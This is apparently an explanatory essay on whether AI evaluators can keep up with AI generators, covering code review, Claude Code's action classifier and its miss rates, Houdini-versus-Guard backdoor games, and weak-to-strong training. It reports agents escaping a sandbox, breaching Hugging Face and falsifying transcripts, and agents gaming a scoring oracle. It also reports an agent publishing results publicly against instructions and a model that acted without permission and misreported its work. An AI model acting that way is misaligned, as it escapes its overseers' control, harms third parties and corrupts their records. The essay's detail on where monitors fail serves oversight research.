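The amount of code that no person reviewed grew faster than the percentages suggest, because the number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were 310 by the end of the period. If the percentages apply to those totals, the number without any human review rose ninefold, from 11 to 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people did more real reviewing in total but far less per change.

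In Shlegeris's terms, the company had cut its human budget per change without deciding which changes most needed a person. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how much code is reviewed and how closely, decide in advance which changes can go without human review, and track the code that people no longer check. A company that followed this advice could have an AI review the wording of its help pages and keep its engineers' time for code that moves money.

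The available measures of quality did not get worse. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly, and developers did not follow AI-written changes with bug fixes more often than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Like the fall in rollbacks at Google, a stable rate of reversals is almost no evidence about concealed harm.

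The company was enthusiastic about AI and set no limit on AI spending, so other companies may not see the same gains in output. It is also unclear how far its experience with review applies elsewhere. But it shows how human review can decline while every measure managers see looks good.

### Testing whether the parts are enough

Neither case shows how often reviewers miss harm that spans several changes. Researchers could measure this by having skilled people and AI systems plant harms in a working program of a million lines. Some harms would require only one change, and others would require two, three or five changes that each have a sensible purpose. One group of reviewers would judge the changes one at a time as they arrived. Another group would have the same number of hours to examine the finished program however they liked.

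If the first group caught the divided harms about as often as the others, that would be strong evidence that checking changes separately is enough for these kinds of harm. If its recall dropped from 90% to 30% when a harm needed three changes, the calculation with 5,000 changes would be far too optimistic. Comparing the first group with the second would show whether reviewers failed because they saw only one change at a time or because the harms were hard to find anyway.

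The researchers would also need to repeat the test on programs of 10,000 and 100,000 lines, with the same review time per thousand lines. If recall fell as programs grew, that would mean the effort of checking rises faster than the amount of code. They should also record which harms each reviewer misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of the harms. If they miss 1% in common, their errors look independent, but if they miss 8% in common, the second reviewer adds very little.

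Isolation lets engineers test the program without relying on reviewers to notice bad code. They could replace the pay calculation with the most hostile version they can write, leave the other parts unchanged, and try to make the program pay an outside account. If skilled attackers fail with each part in turn, the company has good reason to think no single bad part can cause that theft, however well a generator disguises it. The attackers would also have to try hostile versions of several parts at once, because one generator may have written them all and could make them work together.

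Random in-depth checks cannot replace these tests when a single flaw could do great damage. If about 300 randomly chosen changes all passed, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of changes contain concealed harm, and it might well be able to check that many. But if exactly one of the 5,000 changes is harmful, the company would have to check 4,750 of them for a 95% chance of including it.

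## Whether the advantage extends to actions

A company can delay releasing a million lines of code until it has checked them, but an agent's action takes effect when the agent performs it, so an evaluator may have only seconds to stop it.

Suppose the company with the payroll program gives an agent access to its database, its file store and its code. It asks the agent to move last year's pay records to a new archive and clear up whatever is left. The agent does four things:

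1. It reads the records from the database.
2. It copies them to the archive, but the copy stops halfway.
3. It posts a list of the moved records in a shared folder, so that staff can check it.
4. It deletes the originals.

Each step looks sensible, but step 3 leaks people's salaries if the folder is public, and step 4 destroys half the records if only half were copied. The deletion command looks the same whether or not the copy finished. To judge it, the evaluator has to know the state of the company's systems and what the person who gave the order intended. A code reviewer, by contrast, can usually find most of what she needs in the codebase.

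A reviewer can run code on invented data and throw the results away, and she can rehearse some actions too. Many tools can list the files that a command would delete without deleting them, though the list doesn't show whether anyone still needs the files. Rehearsing an email to customers can't show how they will respond, and other people's reactions are also what make plans so hard to check in theory.

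Some actions can't be undone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that was told to post its research results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but published them in a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cite it.

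Companies can make more actions reversible. If deleted records stay in a bin for 30 days, somebody can count the archive next week and restore what is missing. Delaying payments gives a similar chance to intervene, but there is no comparable safeguard against a leak.

### Checking each step, the result or the whole sequence

An evaluator can look at the archive job at three points.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
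|---|---|---|
| Before each action | The list going to a public folder, if the evaluator knows that the folder is public | A deletion that is harmful only because an earlier copy failed |
| After the job | Missing records, when somebody counts them | The chance to prevent a leak |
| Across the sequence, as the agent works | A deletion that follows a failed copy | Harm that a single step completes, or that several agents cause together |

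A check before an action has to be quick, or the agent will spend most of its time waiting, but a check afterwards can take as long as the company's budget per action allows.

A long sequence can help the evaluator, because a harmful plan with several recognisably dangerous steps gives her several chances to stop it. But if she wrongly believes that the user has approved the whole plan, she will probably let every step pass.

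### Harm that shows in the command and harm that doesn't

Anthropic has published examples of actions that it blocked or wanted to block. In one, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand containers in the company's computing cluster. Most people would question this action even without knowing the background.

Other actions look wrong only when compared with the task the agent was given. One agent needed read-only access to billing records but asked for a role with full control of the account. The role is legitimate, and an administrator might have good reason to ask for it.

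In other cases, even the command and the request together aren't enough to show whether an action is harmful. A user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent chose the job with the closest name. Whether that was harmless depended on who owned the job. Similarly, sending code to a repository is routine for a coding agent, but it is a leak if the code is private and the repository is public.

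An evaluator can often deal with doubtful cases by asking the user, which is much easier than proving that a program is safe. But she first has to notice that a case is doubtful, and users who get too many questions stop reading them.

### How often an action classifier is wrong

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and a later count found 97%. In auto mode, a model called a classifier makes most of these decisions by allowing or blocking each action.

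The classifier does not check the agent's actions when it reads files or edits them inside the project folder. For most other actions, a fast first stage either allows the action or flags it, and a second stage reasons only about flagged actions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

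Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

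Suppose ten actions in 10,000 overstep. At these rates, the full classifier would block about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones, so its precision would be around 17%. But a false alarm here usually means the agent has to retry once, so many more false alarms are acceptable than in code review.

The 17% miss rate comes from so few actions that the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The set also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it has the same weakness as testing a code reviewer on known bugs.

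In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had written "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), which didn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on actions that overstepped. Anthropic thinks one reason is that the agent's framing influenced the verdict. Debate and prover-verifier training rely on a generator's explanations to help the evaluator, whereas this evaluator did better without them. However, without the results of commands, it would receive the command to delete the payroll records but not the error message from the failed copy.

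### Tests built to find the weak spots

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though Apollo had already shown Anthropic some of the attacks in that figure. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

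Another stress test, described in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, gave much worse results. It used 128 scenarios based on routine jobs such as restarting a service or deleting old files. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that overstepped (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 permitted ones. The classifier missed 70.3% of the overstepping actions that reached it. Those figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, so a better one would not have stopped them.

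BestHub points out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the scenarios deliberately put targets the agent was allowed to touch next to ones it wasn't. Another Claude model labeled which actions overstepped, with some human checking, so some of the labels may be wrong.

Auto mode missed 5.7% of the artificial leaks, 17% of the real actions that overstepped, and 81% of the actions in a test about the limits of permission. The sets differ in many ways, but the rise in miss rates fits the idea that checking gets harder as less of the harm is visible in the command itself.

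People can fail to stop a harmful action even when the harm is plain. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session that included one request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They presumably could recognise the commands as dangerous, so they most likely weren't reading carefully. None of their own work was at stake, though, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

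The testers stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. Adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A tired human approver therefore adds almost no protection against the classifier's misses, though an attentive expert might add more.

### What watching the whole sequence adds

Auto mode can use earlier messages and commands as context, but it decides on one action at a time. OpenAI found this approach inadequate for an internal model that worked alone for long periods. OpenAI describes one case in which the model took steps that could each look acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved.

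OpenAI suspended internal use of the model and built a monitor that follows the session as it develops. If the agent seems to be getting around a limit, the monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it. In the archive job, such a monitor could connect the deletion with the copy that had failed two steps earlier.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low-severity. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI published no counts or false-alarm rate, and the replays did not always reproduce the original behaviour.

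One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every process the agent could stop on its machine, but it timed out before it ran. A better test would grade such a miss by the damage the command could have done.

### When people noticed the attack on Hugging Face

The largest public record of agents' unauthorised actions comes from an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

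OpenAI set out in its own technical report who noticed what.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about network scanning, and staff traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | They took the service offline, made fixes and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
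| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led OpenAI to evidence that matched Hugging Face's | OpenAI recognised its agents' likely part and began to contain them |

The victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were behind it, although OpenAI had evidence. Around late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The alert on 27 June was correct, and staff traced it to the right test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

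Higher recall would not have helped with the June alert, because somebody received it and let the test continue. Staff handled the early signs as separate problems, and the leaders of incident response didn't grasp how significant the agents' messages were. People who judge alerts one at a time can miss what they mean together, and the same is true of actions.

Reviewing the record afterwards was also hard. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators used an estimated $400,000 of computing credits and left much of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice.

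Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of what the agent had done, and the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of them. The falsifications METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but METR couldn't rule out better ones. A code reviewer can insist that the company run exactly the text she has read, whereas someone who reviews past actions depends on a record that the agent may have altered.

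### Faster alarms and a duty to stop

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded attack through it. In the replay, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This shows that the record contained recognisable signs of the attack in time to act on them. But OpenAI knew what had happened when it expanded the system, so the replay is weak evidence of how reliably it would detect a new kind of attack.

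An incident on 20 September is better evidence because nobody staged it. A model in training reached the live internet, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). We can't tell from one detected incident how many, if any, the monitor missed.

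OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports. On 27 June, doubt had counted in favour of continuing. It is now a reason to pause, which applies Leike's rule about unsupported research to actions.

The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. This is evidence of an evaluation-generation gap in effort only if the monitor catches most of the harm, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it does.

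### Making the case before training starts

All these checks begin when a model is already acting, but a safety case comes earlier. UK AISI's *Safety cases at AISI* defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries.

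In September 2026, OpenAI proposed building such cases for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models practise tasks and earn rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would train models not to exploit flaws in their tasks, contain them in sandboxes that other models have tried to break out of, and monitor them with a system that can pause a run automatically. They would also store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, which addresses one of the problems METR encountered.

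OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of OpenAI's process and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the September proposal would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would be a vast improvement.

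A safety case has to cover everything a model might do during a run. Like the claim that a program has no flaw, it may have no short proof. Some parts of the case are easier to test than others. A company can test containment by having its strongest models attack the sandbox, and test monitoring by staging harmful actions and counting how many trigger an alert. It is harder to show that the model wouldn't try to cause harm, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

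OpenAI has also acted on unfavourable evidence, cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went ahead without asking permission and wasn't always honest about what it had done. But the company that wants to train a model also writes the safety case and runs the review, so an independent evaluator would add a check on whether the argument is sound.

### The record that would settle it

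Published error rates leave out harmful actions that nobody noticed. To find those, auditors would have to randomly sample agents' sessions, including ones that no check had flagged, and spend hours on each. They would need the original request, the agent's permissions, the state of the affected systems at each step, and a record of the agent's actions that it couldn't alter.

Serious harm is probably too rare for a random sample to contain many cases, so researchers should also stage harmful actions in copies of real company systems. Some would be obvious from one command, some would be harmful only because of what the user had or hadn't allowed, and others would take three or ten ordinary-looking steps. Researchers would mix them with honest work and compare single-action checks, sequence monitors and later audits under the same limit on false alarms.

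The score should depend on when the evaluator reacts. If a monitor notices 170 of 200 staged harms, but only 90 of them before the damage becomes irreversible, it has detected 85% and prevented 45%. The prevention rate is what matters for a leak of salaries, but the detection rate may be good enough for deleted records that can be restored for 30 days.

There would be strong evidence that the advantage extends to actions if evaluators stopped harms that depend on permission or on several steps about as often as plain harms, and with much less effort than the agents spent. If they stopped only the plain harms, companies would have reason to give agents narrow permissions and mostly reversible tasks. The record should also show what people did after each alert, because otherwise the alert of 27 June would count as a success.

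## Whether the advantage lasts as models get stronger

Even a complete record of this kind would describe only today's monitors watching today's agents. The next generator will be more skilled, and how well oversight holds up will depend partly on who does the checking. A company could use an equally strong model from another developer, another copy of the generator, or an older and weaker model. It might prefer the older model because a generator that hides harmful work could get its own copies to approve it. People usually do some of the checking too, and they don't improve with each new model release.

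### Houdini against the Guard

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which one model, called the Houdini, tries to evade the oversight of another, called the Guard.

In the backdoor-code game, the Houdini starts with a correct solution to a competition programming problem. It generates five ideas for backdoors and builds the most promising one. The altered program must pass tests hidden from the Houdini but give a wrong answer on an input the Houdini specifies. The Houdini has up to five attempts to meet these conditions. The Guard then reads the program with its comments removed and judges five times whether it contains a backdoor. The majority verdict counts.

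Engels and colleagues scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each model has one rating as a Houdini (*H*) and another as a Guard (*G*), chosen to fit the results of all the pairings:

*P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))*

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. If the Houdini is rated 400 points higher, the Guard wins about 9% of games. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The comparison shows how much a gain in general ability improves a model's skill at hiding backdoors and at catching them.

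If the evaluator's general ability keeps pace with the generator's, whether its advantage lasts depends on how much each side gains from that ability. In the backdoor game, the Guards started ahead, and even the strongest Houdinis won no more than about half their games against the weakest Guards. But general ability raised the Houdinis' ratings faster. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Guards start 200 rating points ahead, and each point of general ability adds one point to a Houdini's rating and 0.2 to a Guard's. The lead is gone after both sides gain 250 points of general ability. An online summary, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, warns that a future model could be better as a Houdini than as a Guard.

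The other games were the party game Mafia, a debate before a judge, and a simulated escape from an AI company. In all three, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, so equal progress on both sides would favour oversight.

The trend in the backdoor game is also less worrying given why the Houdinis improved. Up to early 2025, stronger models built more backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to fool a Guard than those of weaker models. That kind of improvement stops once a model can build a working backdoor nearly every time.

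Honest mistakes may still become harder to catch as models get stronger. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that weak generators often contradict themselves, which makes their wrong answers easy to reject. Strong generators are more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the wrong answer looks sound.

### When the evaluator falls behind

Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the generator's general rating were 400 points higher than the evaluator's. With a gap that large, people would prefer the generator's answers to the evaluator's about ten times out of eleven.

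Their estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Several small steps can work better than one large step, but every step has to succeed. The table uses whichever number of steps gives the highest chance of success.

| Game | What the stronger model tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
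| Backdoor code | Hide a flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Debate | Convince the judge of the answer it has to defend | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Avoid exposure as the hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

The debate figure is close to the 50% a judge would get by guessing. All four figures are extrapolations, because the general ratings of the models in the study spanned only 274 points.

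The 10% for code could be wrong in either direction. It assumes that the Houdinis' ratings keep rising in a straight line, although they improved by building more working backdoors, which has a limit. On the other hand, the backdoors were often obvious to people, and real attacks can spread across many files. A Guard could also win every game by flagging every program, because the rules don't penalise false alarms.

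The general direction is more trustworthy than the number. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern on mathematics problems when one model checked another's answers. Checking improved the results more when the checker was larger, and less when the model that wrote the answers was larger.

### A model that checks its own work

Song and colleagues mainly studied models that check their own answers. A model wrote 128 answers to each question and scored them all, and the researchers kept the ones with the best scores. They defined the gap as the difference in accuracy between the kept answers and the full set. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones has a gap of zero.

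This gap showed no steady trend with model size. But a strong model makes few errors, so it has little room to improve. Song and colleagues therefore also measured a relative gap, the improvement as a share of the model's original error rate. If checking raises one model's accuracy from 50% to 60% and another's from 90% to 93%, the relative gaps are 20% and 30%. With some ways of checking, such as reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used to train the model.

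A check that is easy in theory still takes some skill to carry out. The smallest models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. On small sudoku puzzles, only models with around 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) improved much, and one of them went from about 9% correct to 26%.

Song and colleagues trained models on answers the models themselves had approved, then repeated the process. This soon stopped helping, and the gap was nearly zero after two or three rounds. One likely reason is that the models settled on wrong answers they couldn't recognise as wrong. A generator trained only against its own verdicts could run into the same limit.

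Trivia questions showed almost no gap at any model size, which Song and colleagues put down to a model either knowing a fact or not. But Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap when they taught eight open models invented facts, such as a cure for a disease that doesn't exist. The models generally learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed once they could do both. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For facts, the gap seems to depend on how thoroughly a model has learned the material, as well as on its size.

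Davidson and colleagues also replaced some of the invented facts with new versions. The models then gave the new answer when asked, but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If code review works the same way, a model could stop using an encryption function that is no longer safe and still approve it in someone else's code.

### Mistakes that different models share

OpenAI's code reviewer uses the same underlying model as the generator it checks, so the two may share blind spots. A reviewer from another developer should help, but perhaps less than it used to.

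Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the figure is actually 91%, they have covered half the distance from chance to perfect agreement:

*(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5*

Both models are then wrong on 5.5% of the questions. The second model gets only 45% of the first one's errors right, whereas a model whose errors were independent of the first's would get 90% of them right.

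In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) used a refined version of this measure that also accounts for whether two models pick the same wrong answer and how confident they are. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for chance.

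Models also judged similar models more generously. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The bias remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

The models in this study are now old, and multiple-choice questions are very different from code review. Still, the trend counts against relying on a panel of AI reviewers. Checks of different kinds may help more than extra models. Song and colleagues found that even a single model, asked to check its answers in different ways, often reached different verdicts, and that keeping only answers that passed several of these checks usually improved accuracy. Tests and proofs differ from an AI reviewer much more than two prompts differ from each other.

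### What training for approval leaves behind

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that oversight could fail even if no model ever tries to deceive anyone. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, and people use the results to decide whether the next model is safe to deploy.

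Their main argument starts from the fact that developers train these agents on human approval. This training discourages the errors that reviewers notice, so most of the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

For example, suppose a generator makes 100 errors in a large project. Reviewers catch 90% of the 50 easy ones and 10% of the 50 hard ones, or 50 in all. Now suppose training reduces each kind by the same percentage that reviewers catch. Five easy errors and 45 hard ones remain, and reviewers catch about nine of them. The project has half as many errors, but the share that reviewers catch has dropped from 50% to 18%.

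The number of errors that reviewers miss has also fallen, from 50 to 41, so in this example training has made the code slightly better. But people who see so few errors may wrongly think the code is nearly free of them. Training makes the code worse only if it also encourages new errors, as when a rater prefers a program that is faster because it skips a security check.

Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect people to overlook errors. AI agents may make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model being tested that it is in a test. The agents may also rely on arguments that people can't follow.

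Separate results can also mislead when combined. Ten studies that rely on the same false assumption can all wrongly indicate that a dangerous model is safe, just as ten checks with the same blind spot can all miss a theft.

In most fields, people eventually discover such errors when later work contradicts them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research can't rely on this, because one wrong verdict could put a dangerous model into use. Their argument is weaker for ordinary code, where use can expose errors. Wrong payslips will lead to complaints within a month, but people may not notice a flaw that matters only once, in an emergency, until it is too late.

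### Which judgements about code are fuzzy?

Bowkis and colleagues borrow Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear success criteria that experts agree on, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, although it is hard to write down a rule for doing so. The troublesome tasks are the fuzzy ones that people systematically misjudge, because using more raters or averaging more carefully won't correct the error.

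They count writing code for an experiment as crisp. Judging a whole codebase is a mixture.

| Question about the payroll program | Crisp or fuzzy? |
|---|---|
| Does it pass its tests? | Crisp |
| Can it pay an account that isn't on the approved list? | Crisp, once somebody has defined the rule precisely |
| Do the tests cover enough cases? | Fuzzy, because engineers disagree about which failures are worth testing |
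| Is the routine for old file formats more complicated than it needs to be? | Fuzzy |
| Is the comment that explains an odd line convincing? | Fuzzy, and people may judge it badly if the generator wrote it to convince them |

Christiano's case is strongest on crisp questions, since a working attack settles whether a flaw is real. But a reviewer who rejects code on suspicion, as Leike recommends, is mostly answering fuzzy questions, because she has to decide whether something is odd before anyone can show that it is harmful. If models improve faster on crisp tasks than on fuzzy ones, they may become excellent at confirming attacks but improve much less at noticing well-disguised code.

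### Leike's view in January 2026

Leike, who is now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than ever and that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. Anthropic's models behaved much better in these audits in November 2025 than in May, and OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. He called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

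He also wrote that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what models produced. Many current methods depend on this and won't work the same way once people can't understand the output, a problem he considered unsolved. His team had spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and had made little progress. Their best guess was that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help models reason about them bring little improvement.

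Leike doesn't think people have to solve the problem for much smarter systems themselves. He thinks they need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. People can read the work of a researcher at their own level. Where models can't judge well which ideas are promising, people could let them try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments.

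A commenter on the post objects that people can't check fuzzy judgements separately from the rest of the work. A model that writes a new codebase makes dozens of them, such as how to structure the code and which patterns to flag. This is a good objection to Leike's remedies, because repeating an experiment can expose a lucky result but not a bad assumption that every repetition shares.

His argument that people can read the work of a human-level researcher is stronger, but it depends on how much there is to read. His audits also predate the July attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason not to assume that the improvement in 2025 will continue.

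### Learning from a weaker teacher

If people can no longer check a model's work reliably, they may have to train it on judgements that are often wrong. In weak-to-strong training, a weak model stands in for them and labels examples for a stronger one. The strong model may already be able to tell good answers from bad ones, so the labels only have to bring out that ability. It can learn to ignore random errors in the labels, but it may copy consistent ones.

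Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

*(trained student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)*

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the ceiling is 90%, training has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, and it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. Training closed much less of the gap between the weak model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Goel and colleagues later tested 12 pairs of small models on 15 tasks, and the average scores imply that training closed about 46% of the equivalent gap. The students gained more when their mistakes differed from the teacher's.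 If models' errors keep becoming more alike, this method could also lose some of its value.

Anthropic has since given the problem to AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues first spent seven days tuning four existing methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. The best method recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

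The results were weaker elsewhere. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, but another method worked only on mathematics. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, it added half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect they set it up poorly.

The 97% may also be inflated, because the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked and see the score each time. Some changed one prediction at a time and checked whether the score went up to work out the correct label. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks.

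The experiment also gives some support to Leike's claim that research is easier to judge than to do. Wen and colleagues needed far less time to understand and verify the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They expect this to change if developers reward only results, and they suggest training agents to explain their ideas clearly.

None of this shows that weak-to-strong training would catch concealed harm. A strong reviewer trained on weaker reviewers' verdicts might learn to flag harmful code, or it might learn to flag only the code that the weaker reviewers would flag. The code task in Anthropic's experiment was about whether solutions were correct, so we can't use it to determine which the reviewer would learn.

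### The trend that would decide

The most useful measurement would be how recall on concealed harm changes from one generation of models to the next. Engels and colleagues came close to this when they found that stronger models' working backdoors were no harder to catch, but their models date from early 2025 or before. Researchers could run the blind test proposed earlier on each new generation, with working harms hidden among real code changes. They should keep the limit on false alarms and the ratio of review effort to disguise effort constant.

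They would need to plot recall separately for an equally strong evaluator from another developer, a copy of the generator, a model one generation older, and people working with each of these. If recall stayed near 90% for several generations, even with the older model, Leike's plan to proceed in small steps would seem sound. A fall from 90% to 75% to 55% with an equally strong evaluator would favour Wentworth's view, because it would mean disguise was improving faster than detection. If recall stayed high with equally strong evaluators but fell sharply with older ones, companies would have to use their newest models as reviewers, and oversight would depend on whether those models were honest.

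Planted harm can't test what Bowkis and colleagues say about honest errors, because they worry about errors nobody would think to plant. Researchers would instead have to re-examine work that reviewers had approved, using a method that had played no part in training the generator. If this check found fewer serious errors in approved work with each generation of models, training for approval would be working. If it kept finding as many while reviewers reported fewer each year, Bowkis and colleagues would be right.
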